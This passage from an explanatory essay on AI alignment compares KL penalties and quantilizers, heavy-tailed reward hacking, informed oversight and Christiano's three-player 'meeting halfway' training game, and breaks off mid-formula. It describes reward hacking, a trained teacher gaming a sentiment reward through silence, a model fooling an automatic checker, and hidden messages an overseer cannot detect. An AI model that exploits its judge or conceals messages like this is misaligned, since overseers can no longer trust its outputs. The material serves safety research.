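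$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

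So a system that maximises a penalised reward is also imitating the reference policy reweighted by the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about good behaviour and the reward as evidence that updates that belief.

The formula also shows how the penalty can fail. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares the odds of two outputs under the optimal policy. These are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in proxy reward. If the proxy gives the worse output a higher reward, this factor raises that output's odds, and the factor has no upper limit.

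### One choice under both methods

Suppose a system has three possible actions. The reference policy takes an ordinary action 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time, and an exploit, which fools the proxy, 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10. With $\beta = 1$, the weights in the formula are $0.9e = 2.45$, $0.099e^2 = 0.73$ and $0.001e^{10} = 22.03$. The exploit's share of the total is $22.03/25.20$, or 87%.

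| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Plain maximisation | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.91 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 5.67 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 3$ | 85.0% | 13.1% | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer, $f = 0.1$ | 0 | 99% | 1% | 2.30 |

The quantilizer takes the good action far more often than the KL method with $\beta = 3$ and exploits the proxy less, although its divergence from the reference policy is about fifty times as large. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large relative increase in the probability of a rare action. With $\beta = 3$ the divergence is only 0.04, but the exploit is 19 times as likely as under the reference policy. The KL method takes the good action at most about 14% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$, because a penalty weak enough to strongly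 favour the good action over the ordinary one favours the exploit even more.

Either method improves on the reference policy only if the exploit is not too harmful. If the other two actions really are worth 1 and 2, the quantilizer is better as long as an exploit does less than about 98 units of damage. For the KL method with $\beta = 3$, the limit is about 0.8 units.

These numbers suit the quantilizer, because the good action and the exploit together make up exactly a tenth of the reference policy's behaviour. With $f = 0.01$ the quantilizer would exploit 10% of the time, and with $f = 0.001$ it would always exploit. To choose $f$ well, a designer needs to know roughly how rare the exploits are.

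The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the size of the reward. If the exploit earned 20 instead of 10, the KL method with $\beta = 3$ would exploit 35% of the time, while the quantilizer would still exploit 1% of the time because it uses only the ranking of actions. A designer can get the same protection from the KL method by capping the reward. With a cap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, the exploit's share falls from 87% to 0.2%. If $\beta$ then shrinks towards zero, the KL method's mix of actions approaches the quantilizer's, with 99% good actions and 1% exploits.

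### When the reference policy is a learned copy

A copy of a person can give positive probability to an action the person never takes. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the KL penalty. Imitation makes KL(person ‖ copy) small, and the penalty makes KL(system ‖ copy) small, but neither limits KL(system ‖ person), the divergence that matters for safety.

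A reinforcement learner can turn a small probability into a large one. If an event has probability $p$ under the copy, making it certain requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the learner to always do something that the copy would do once in 22,026 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealised imitator that considers every computable account of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that copies the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises the reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. Once the event occurs, the system can switch to maximising,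 and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be only about $\Delta$ bits, however long it goes on afterwards. $\Delta$ is smaller when the event and the reward are simpler.

More data barely helps, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

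Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. Another played a teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They therefore gave the teacher a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

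The teacher learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in reply, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave the teacher a reliable reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowed divergence from the copy on the first few silences. After those, the copy itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the teacher with a 10-nat limit 85% of the time, and over the one with a 20-nat limit 89% of the time.

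The experiment supports part of the theory, that a maximiser can steer a copy into simple behaviour and keep it there with little measured departure from the copy. It doesn't test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are always simple. Cohen and colleagues also judged, without measuring, that real teachers would stay silent like this less than once in 22,000 conversations. They trained seven teachers and discarded one that had learned too little, so the evidence comes from six. The idealised imitator can't be built, so the theorem is a warning about very careful predictors and not a calculation about any current model.

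The proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the reference policy. If the imitator's set of plausible models includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any KL budget measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. The system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

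### Rare, enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a failure that can happen even with a perfect reference policy. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get a high average proxy reward by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error.

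Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, which is a heavy tail, or $e^{-t}$, which is a light one. A new policy makes these rewards more common, raising its average reward by about 10 or more. Its divergence from the reference policy is as follows:

| | Above 1,000, 1% of the time | Above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, light tail | 9.9 | 10.0 |
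| KL divergence, heavy tail | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail | 11.5 | 18.4 |

With a light tail, gaining the extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the rewards become rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues proved that this is true of heavy tails in general. The average proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true value is no higher than the reference policy's. The earlier formula for the optimum also no longer applies, because the total $Z$ is infinite.

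The problem with KL penalties can also arise with quantilizers, which pick at random from all outputs above a reward threshold. Kwa and colleagues studied this method too. If the reward errors are independent of true value and have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the true value back to the reference policy's average. If the errors are independent but have a light enough tail, the true value can instead rise without limit.

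The researchers tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

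Light tails don't explain the over-optimisation curves, in which a larger KL divergence eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, because the answers with the largest errors may also be unusually bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of current RLHF. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but a bound can misrepresent the goal. A trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to account for very large losses.

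A 2026 reply keeps the reward and changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x P(x)^\alpha\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Rényi divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. In the table, it rises as the trick becomes more extreme. As its order $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, which a quantilizer limits to $1/f$. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. They also report that higher orders kept the proxy closer to a better measure of quality in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed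 rewards and with attacks on the reward model. The proof limits how much a system can gain from extreme errors, but it doesn't show that the system will do better work.

### Correcting the score as well

An anchor works better when the score has fewer errors on the outputs the system will end up producing. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that overrates a few rare outputs, much like the exploit in the three-action example. Experts usually check a judge on the original model's typical outputs, which seldom include an exploit, so the judge seems accurate.

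They recommend labelling outputs from a model already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$, even without that weighting, a sample of three actions from the optimised system would almost certainly include an exploit. In a simplified case with 100 bad outputs that together make up one output in 1,000, their bounds imply that about 1,500 labels chosen this way are enough to find every bad output with 95% probability. When the penalty is weak, the system may still produce bad outputs after more than 70,000 labels on typical outputs. The simplified case assumes that labelling one bad output reveals nothing about the others, which exaggerates the difficulty. The method also assumes that the judge is roughly right overall, which developers usually can't check. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting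 the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels on the original model's outputs did not.

Another approach lowers the reward when the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a pessimistic version of the reward as $-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average runs over plausible values of $r$. If the exploit's true reward is equally likely to be 10 or −10 and $\beta = 1$, the pessimistic reward is about −9.3, so the system will avoid the exploit. This helps only if the uncertainty is detected, and developers who estimate it by comparing several reward models can miss it if the models all make the same mistake.

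### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Recent papers differ on whether to use a KL penalty, even when they use the same algorithm. GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem, originally included one. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps it, with a fixed reference policy. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, sets the penalty's weight to $\beta = 0.1$ to prevent over-optimisation. *iGRPO* (2026) includes the penalty in training for mathematical reasoning, and its 14-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests rose from 75.4% to 78.2%. A model can therefore improve with the penalty in place, although this result doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

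Other methods remove the KL penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has none. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero because the penalty limits the exploration needed to find new ways of reasoning. It aimed to teach a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the original model rarely did. In terms of the three-action example, the reference policy took the good action too rarely.

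The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when an automatic checker marks the answers and the model can't fool it. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that developers can't assume the model won't fool the checker. A small penalty may make little difference anyway. If an answer earns 1 when the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, then $\beta = 0.1$ lets the optimal policy multiply the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This is only a rough guide for GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

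When the reward comes from a learned model, the evidence favours some kind of restraint on training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several restraints and reports that training without any mostly gave modest gains. With a KL penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model's result rose from 26.3% to 52.8%. Limiting the gradients, the signals that determine each training update, worked better than the penalty when the reward model was weak.

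Some penalties that look similar have another purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term kept the model near the version of itself that had produced the latest training data. Since the model had started from scratch, this stabilised training without holding the model near human behaviour. All these are research methods, and the largest AI companies may do something different.

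### When the reference policy could not match its examples

Anchoring cannot reliably fix a policy that rarely does the right thing, such as that of the robot that can stack blocks only slowly. Suppose mimicry has taught the robot to drop the pile 99.9% of the time and to stack slowly once in 1,000 attempts. A quantilizer with $f = 0.1$ can raise the success rate to only 1%, because it can make any action, harmful or useful, at most ten times as likely. With $f = 0.001$ the robot could stack every time, but it would instead choose any equally rare exploit that scored higher. A KL penalty weak enough to make slow stacking common would also let such an exploit become common. If the reference policy never stacks slowly, neither method will make the robot do so.

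If a language model has learned to state things it doesn't know, "I don't know" may be very unlikely under the reference policy. A penalty for leaving that policy is then partly a penalty for admitting ignorance. The reference policy therefore has to be safe and competent enough that good behaviour is reasonably common under it.

Christiano suggested two possible ways to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting weaknesses in its overseer, and called them "tricky but maybe helpful". One was a KL constraint that keeps the system near an attempted imitation, as a quantilizer-like method would. The other was meeting halfway, which, unlike the constraint, changes the demonstrations so that they include something the learner can do. His larger concern was that the overseer's weaknesses need fixing anyway, because a competitive system will also have to search for high-scoring actions when people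 use it.

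## Can the demonstrator choose examples that the learner can copy?

A demonstrator can do a task in a way that suits the learner's abilities instead of their own. In Christiano's "meeting halfway", a judging program tries to tell the person and the learner apart. The learner tries to resemble the person, and the person tries to resemble the learner while still doing the task. This solves the block-stacking problem because the person can stack slowly enough for the robot to copy. The scheme needs a method that both can use, a judge that can recognise success, and a person who understands what the judge looks for. Training doesn't reward the learner for results in the outside world, which removes many dangers. However, the learner still maximises a score and may exploit whatever the judge misses. A related theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, shows that the best example for teaching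 a goal can differ from the best performance.

### The three-player game

Christiano's description on Arbital names the players. Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system that learns the task, and Eva is a discriminator, a second AI system that guesses which of them produced what. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality, and nobody needs a formal test of that quality. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task:

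- Hugh must always accomplish it. Among the ways of doing so, he looks for one that Eva will take for Arthur's.
- Arthur has no information about what the task is for. It tries to produce something that Eva will take for Hugh's.
- Eva tries to label both attempts correctly.

Arthur and Eva play the same game as the learner and discriminator in adversarial imitation, but Hugh's role is new. In ordinary adversarial imitation the demonstrations are fixed, so only the learner can reduce the difference between its behaviour and the demonstrator's. Here Hugh can also reduce it, by choosing demonstrations closer to Arthur's behaviour.

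If Eva guesses right, it receives a payoff of 1 and Arthur receives −1. If Eva guesses wrong, it receives −1 and Arthur receives 1. Hugh has no payoff of his own, but he wants Eva to guess wrong, so he and Arthur are in effect a team.

The players repeat the game until one of them is stuck, which can happen in three ways. Eva may be unable to tell the other two apart, Hugh may be unable to do the task while imitating Arthur, or Arthur may be unable to imitate Hugh. In the first case the training has worked, provided Eva would have noticed if Arthur were failing.

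Playing a full round for every decision would take too much human work. In everyday use, Arthur receives information about the situation, including what its users want, and proposes an action, which the system usually just carries out. Occasionally, either at random or because another AI system suspects a mistake, everything pauses before the action happens and a review begins:

1. Hugh and Eva study the situation. Neither sees Arthur's proposal.
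2. Hugh questions Eva to learn how it will judge. He may also use other AI assistants.
3. Hugh produces an action of his own, which does what he would want Arthur to do and which Eva is likely to attribute to Arthur.
4. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which.

Training teaches Arthur to choose every action as though a review were taking place, so a few reviews can shape its behaviour in all the decisions that aren't reviewed.

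### Stacking blocks and collecting stars

The person in Christiano's block-stacking example takes three seconds and drops the pile 5% of the time, while the robot needs ten seconds. If Eva guesses as well as possible, the payoffs above give Arthur these averages:

| What Arthur does | Hugh stacks in 3 seconds | Hugh stacks in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | −1 | −0.05 |
| Stacks slowly, drops 5% | −0.9975 | 0 |
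| Always drops the pile | −0.95 | −0.95 |

When Hugh works at his natural speed, Eva has to guess blindly only if he and Arthur both drop the pile, so Arthur does best by always dropping it. When Hugh slows down, Arthur does best by stacking slowly too. The table assumes that Hugh still has accidents at the slower speed. If slowing down prevented them, or if he discarded the failed attempts, Arthur would do best by never dropping the pile.

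Hugh can learn that he should slow down from how Eva classifies slow stacks. If Eva attributes three-second stacks to Hugh, he can pass for Arthur by taking ten seconds. If she instead attributes standing piles to Hugh, Arthur can pass for him by stacking slowly. Eva will then learn to attribute slow stacks to Arthur, which gives Hugh a reason to slow down. In both cases, Hugh and Arthur can end up stacking slowly, and Eva can no longer tell them apart.

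Another example on Arbital is a video game in which the learner should score as well as it can without doing anything a person wouldn't. The person sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Under Abbeel and Ng's method, Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways.

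In Christiano's scheme, the person inspects the rule. If Eva's classifier is a weighted sum of features, they can sometimes read the weight on stars directly. Otherwise they can play the game and watch what makes Eva guess "human", or use tools for analysing the classifier. The person then stops collecting stars and gets the highest score they can without them. The developer retrains Eva, which has to find another difference, and the process repeats. If the star was worth 10 of the person's usual 100 points, the demonstrations now earn 90, and the learner has a chance of earning 90 too.

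Some differences are harder for a person to remove. The learner may take paths through the game world that a human hand can't easily reproduce. Christiano suggests having the person control an AI avatar with instructions such as "move to point X" and leave the fine movements to the avatar. He also suggests using gradient descent, an automatic search by small adjustments, to find a path that is close to the person's but fools Eva. This is riskier, because a tiny change can fool a classifier without making the path easier for the learner to follow.

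### The intersection of human and learner

Christiano says the scheme can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. Loosely, this is an imaginary worker with only the abilities they share. The intersection can be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move.

The exact definition depends on Eva. Let $W_H$ be the set of ways in which Hugh can learn to do the task, and $W_A$ the set of ways in which Arthur can. Eva's classifier divides all the ways of doing the task into a set $S_H$, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set $S_A$, which it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn a division for which

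$$W_H \cap S_A = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W_A \cap S_H = \varnothing$$

The first condition means that Hugh can't do the task in any way that looks like Arthur, and the second means that Arthur can't do it in any way that looks like Hugh. For the walker and the crawler, Eva can meet both conditions by putting walking in $S_H$ and crawling in $S_A$. If either player can't do the task at all, Eva can attribute every method to the other, so the intersection can't do it either.

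If Hugh and Arthur share even one method, no such division is possible, however capable Eva is. For example, if both can stack slowly, slow stacking has to go into one of the two sets, and one of the conditions then fails. Even if they share no method, Eva may be unable to learn a dividing line. An Eva that received only arrival times could not tell a walker from a crawler who arrived at the same moment, and their intersection could then cross the room. That would be convenient if the way of moving didn't matter, but this Eva would also miss any damage the crawler did on the way.

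### Does failure show that no shared method exists?

Christiano uses the definition to argue that the scheme does about as well as we could hope. Suppose training has settled and Arthur still fails at the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur. Hugh would switch to any way of succeeding that Eva attributes to Arthur, and Arthur would switch to any that she attributes to Hugh. Since neither has switched, Eva's division satisfies both conditions. Christiano concludes that Arthur can't do the task in a human-like way.

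Hugh will probably fail sometimes when working in an unfamiliar style. Christiano notes on Arbital that robotic control systems routinely do things that a person operating the robot by hand would find very difficult. If Hugh fails, Arthur will copy his failures too. In the table, for example, the best copy of a slow Hugh drops the pile 5% of the time.

The argument also assumes that Eva classifies each attempt separately, but in a review Eva compares two. Suppose that Hugh stacks quickly and never drops the pile, Arthur always drops it, and Eva attributes the faster successful attempt in any pair to Hugh. If only Hugh changes, by slowing down, Eva still identifies him because his pile is the only one standing. If only Arthur changes, by stacking slowly, Eva still identifies it because it is slower than Hugh. Since neither gains by changing alone, both may keep doing what they were doing,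 even though both could stack slowly. A sensible Hugh would slow down anyway if he knew what Arthur could do, but the payoffs give him no incentive to.

Even when the players have a reason to switch, they must find the better method. The definition covers what each player can learn, so a robot that never tried stacking slowly would count as unable to stack slowly, even if it were physically capable of it. Failure is therefore evidence about the training as well as the learner's limits.

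The most demanding premise is that Eva can recognise success. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano says that imitating a whole course of action can guarantee roughly the expert's quality under every notion of "good", as long as the classifier can learn to distinguish levels of quality. He expected quality to be much harder to distinguish in single steps. A classifier may easily tell a winning series of moves in a board game from a losing one, yet be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. In everyday use the scheme compares single actions, so it relies on Eva's judgement where it is likely to be weakest.

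Christiano's remedy is for Hugh and Arthur to justify each step. The justification needn't be in ordinary language. For example, a Go player might mark which groups of stones will survive, and the learner would have to do the same. Another AI system could criticise the proposed moves, with a person sometimes acting as the proposer or the critic. But such data are harder to collect, and a justification helps only if Eva can tell whether it is sound or merely looks sound.

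### What a judge cannot detect

Sometimes no judge, even one more capable than the learner, could recognise success from the result alone. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that while a system chooses its output, it may have thoughts that its overseer doesn't have, so the overseer's score may miss something the system knows.

One of its examples is a Sudoku puzzle for which the system hands in a partly completed grid. The grid is good if it can be completed correctly. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the grid, so it can't tell whether the grid can be completed. In the three-player game, Hugh might hand in part of a real solution while Arthur hands in a grid that breaks no rule but can't be completed. Eva couldn't tell the two grids apart, and the game would stop as if training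 had succeeded.

Hugh can fix this by handing in the full solution as well. Eva can check it easily, and Arthur has to include one too to resemble Hugh. The page states the general case with a one-way function $O$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a string $y$ is good if $y = O(111x)$ for some $x$. A system that started from $x$ can prove that its answer is good by revealing $x$.

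The other example is a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. The overseer can't see such messages, so it has to give clean and tampered pictures the same score. The system can't offer a short proof that its picture is clean, although somebody who knew the code could prove that a picture had been tampered with. A commenter on the page asks how one could get a system to reveal evidence against its own work. The system that plagiarises novels poses the same difficulty, because finding the source proves plagiarism but nothing comparable proves originality. Eva would give Arthur no reason either to hide messages or copy a novel, or to stop doing so.

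The overseer might look at the system's reasoning as well as its output, but would then need to understand how the system works inside. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making the penalty larger when detection is less likely. Suppose one of a million keys would reveal a hidden message and the overseer tries one at random. A penalty a million times the normal size would then have the normal effect on average. The overseer must describe a set of hints (here, the keys) that always includes one that works, and must estimate the chance of detection. The system must also understand the enlarged penalty without experiencing it, since the penalty would almost never occur in training.

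### Does only Hugh pursue results?

Christiano's case for safety is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Training rewards Arthur and Eva only for doing well in a guessing game, so it gives them no incentive to make elaborate plans for anything outside it. Eva adds some protection. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to Arthur, because Hugh would be very unlikely to choose it, and Arthur will lose the round. The developer can also block any action that Eva classifies as probably Arthur's.

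But Arthur still maximises a score, so it has an incentive to exploit Eva's mistakes. The rules limit this in two ways. Arthur's score depends on a single round, so it gains nothing from a scheme that needs several steps, much as under MONA. The score is also calculated on the assumption that the action is under review and hasn't been carried out, so Arthur can't improve it through the action's later effects. Arthur could still gain from an action that misleads Eva, or tampers with the program, when Eva reads it, and a more capable Arthur is more likely to find one. The rules also determine only what training rewards, so they can't exclude a subagent that plays well in training and has some other goal.

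Eva offers little protection against rare disasters because they barely affect Arthur's average payoff, just as they barely affect the behaviour cloning loss. If one action in a million were disastrous and Hugh reviewed one in a thousand at random, he would have about a 0.1% chance of catching a given disaster. Catching it would depend on the other AI system, which looks for likely mistakes.

The claim that Hugh does all the planning also becomes weaker as he gets more help. If an assistant suggests how to do the task and Hugh accepts the suggestion, the assistant has done part of the search for good results. Christiano would train the assistants by the same method, so the safety argument has to hold at every stage.

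### What the scheme requires

Christiano says that experience with generative adversarial networks shows that Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in strength. If Eva recognises all of Arthur's attempts, each earns −1, and Arthur can't learn which came closest. A graded reward like GAIL's would give Arthur more information. If Eva is too weak, Arthur can fool it without doing the task. So Eva must be able to recognise success at something Arthur hasn't yet learned to do. The scheme therefore suits tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform, which is also where Christiano thought it would be useful.

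Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know what would make his work look like Arthur's. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error, or making Eva easy to inspect or able to explain its judgements. He also argues that Eva can commit to a classifier before Hugh chooses his demonstration, because the order of moves doesn't change the essential character of a game between two sides. Hugh then has to study only one classifier, not everything Eva might learn. But Eva must be capable enough to anticipate how Hugh will approach the task. Christiano called this a new kind of transparency and thought its difficulty would be hard to judge without trying it.

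Christiano wrote that an early project might spend thousands of dollars on training data or hundreds of hours collecting it. He recommended setting real-time tasks aside at first, because a person can't easily consult AI assistants in the middle of a movement. That excludes driving and perhaps block stacking, the example that motivated the scheme. He suggested starting with board games, turn-based video games, puzzles, and simple art or music. He expected the human labour per task to fall as learners improve, because only weak learners need many rounds. A strong learner could work out in advance which human-like method the game would lead to, and would need only occasional reviews.

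The largest drawback is lower performance. Hugh may do worse than usual when he works within Arthur's limits, and Arthur has to give up whatever it does well but Hugh can't reproduce. Christiano proposes giving Hugh AI help, as he did for the ceiling on imitation. For example, the walker could demonstrate crawling by operating a machine by remote control. Christiano treats the problem of what to do when humans can't imitate any of the learner's methods as equivalent to the problem of reaching superhuman performance. He was less certain that this kind of help would work here than in his schemes based on approval.

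Meeting halfway could also provide the competent reference policy that quantilizers and KL penalties need. If Hugh stacks slowly, a copy of him will also stack slowly most of the time, and a system kept close to that copy starts from a useful method.

Christiano also thought that researchers were already doing something similar without calling it that. They choose tasks that current systems can manage, and they demonstrate methods that those systems can imitate. In robotics, for example, Stanford course slides on imitation learning list three ways to record demonstrations with a robot's own body: a person can guide its arm by hand, use a remote control, or move a second device that the robot follows. The robot's joints can physically perform any motion recorded this way, but they may not be able to perform one from a video of a human arm. The person may also see or know more than the robot,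 so the robot may be unable to learn a demonstration that it can physically perform. The slides also mention that recording demonstrations may be impractical for some robots, such as four-legged ones.

Christiano was not sure that an explicit game between a person and a discriminator would work better in practice than these informal habits. He valued it mainly because it lets researchers ask in advance what will happen as AI systems become more capable and human attention becomes more expensive.

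### Teaching a goal instead of a method

A demonstrator may also need to depart from their best performance to teach the learner what it doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as well as possible while the robot watches. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask questions or try for itself.

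Their worked example has two turns. The person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out thinking that every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If $\theta = 0.49$, staples are worth slightly more, and the person's choice has these results:

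| Person makes | Value of person's items | Robot then makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who thought only about their own turn would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples but not how slight it is. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 on their own turn and get 4.10 more from the robot. In general, making two staples gives a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each gives 51, so the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert who thought only about their own turn would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5, and would therefore teach the robot the wrong lesson for about 11% of the possible preferences.

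Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. The robot watched one demonstration, inferred the reward and then had to act from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstrator maximised its own reward. The teacher instead chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

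The first term is the path's reward, where $\phi(\tau)$ are its feature totals and $\theta$ are the true weights. The second term, scaled by $\eta$, penalises the path for differing from $\phi_\theta$, the average feature totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights. In one illustration, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas, so the robot learned about both.

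Across 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward more accurately after the teacher's demonstration than after the expert's. The teacher did best when the robot expected a demonstrator who was good but imperfect, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many rewards that would make the same path best. All the demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show that people can teach this well.

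The demonstrator adapts the demonstration for different reasons in the two schemes. In Christiano's scheme, Hugh looks for a method that Arthur can copy, and Arthur never needs to know the goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person conveys the goal and the robot finds its own method. A robot that learned that a standing pile matters far more than speed could stack the blocks in ten seconds without seeing anyone do so. But if it inferred the wrong reward, maximising that reward could lead it to methods no person would accept, whereas Arthur is supposed to stay close to what Hugh has shown.

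Both schemes also depend on person and machine adapting to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for finding the best pair of policies assumes that the two can coordinate perfectly beforehand, though they acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. They still expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help a robot learn, and warn that a system could misread these demonstrations if it assumes they show expert performance. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, is more cautious and suggests that, for complicated robot tasks, a person may find it easier to perform near-optimally than to teach optimally.

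## Has adapting the teacher to the learner worked?

There appears to be no published test of Christiano's full three-player game. Several experiments test its central idea, that a demonstrator should work in a way the learner can copy, though the demonstrator is usually a machine. Students generally learned more from teachers that had adapted to them, most clearly when an ordinary teacher relied on information the student lacked. Gains were smaller in language models. People can also adapt their demonstrations if they get feedback while they work. But several of the machine teachers learned by maximising a reward, so their success doesn't confirm Christiano's claim that the scheme is safe.

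### Penalising what the student can't copy

Robotics researchers often train two policies in a simulator. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning from exact facts, such as the distance to every obstacle. The student receives only what a real robot would have, such as camera images, and learns by imitating the teacher. This is usually faster than reinforcement learning from images, but the teacher may rely on facts that the images don't contain, which creates an imitation gap.

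Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, reduce the gap by changing what the teacher maximises. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student, the teacher's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s))\,\big]$$

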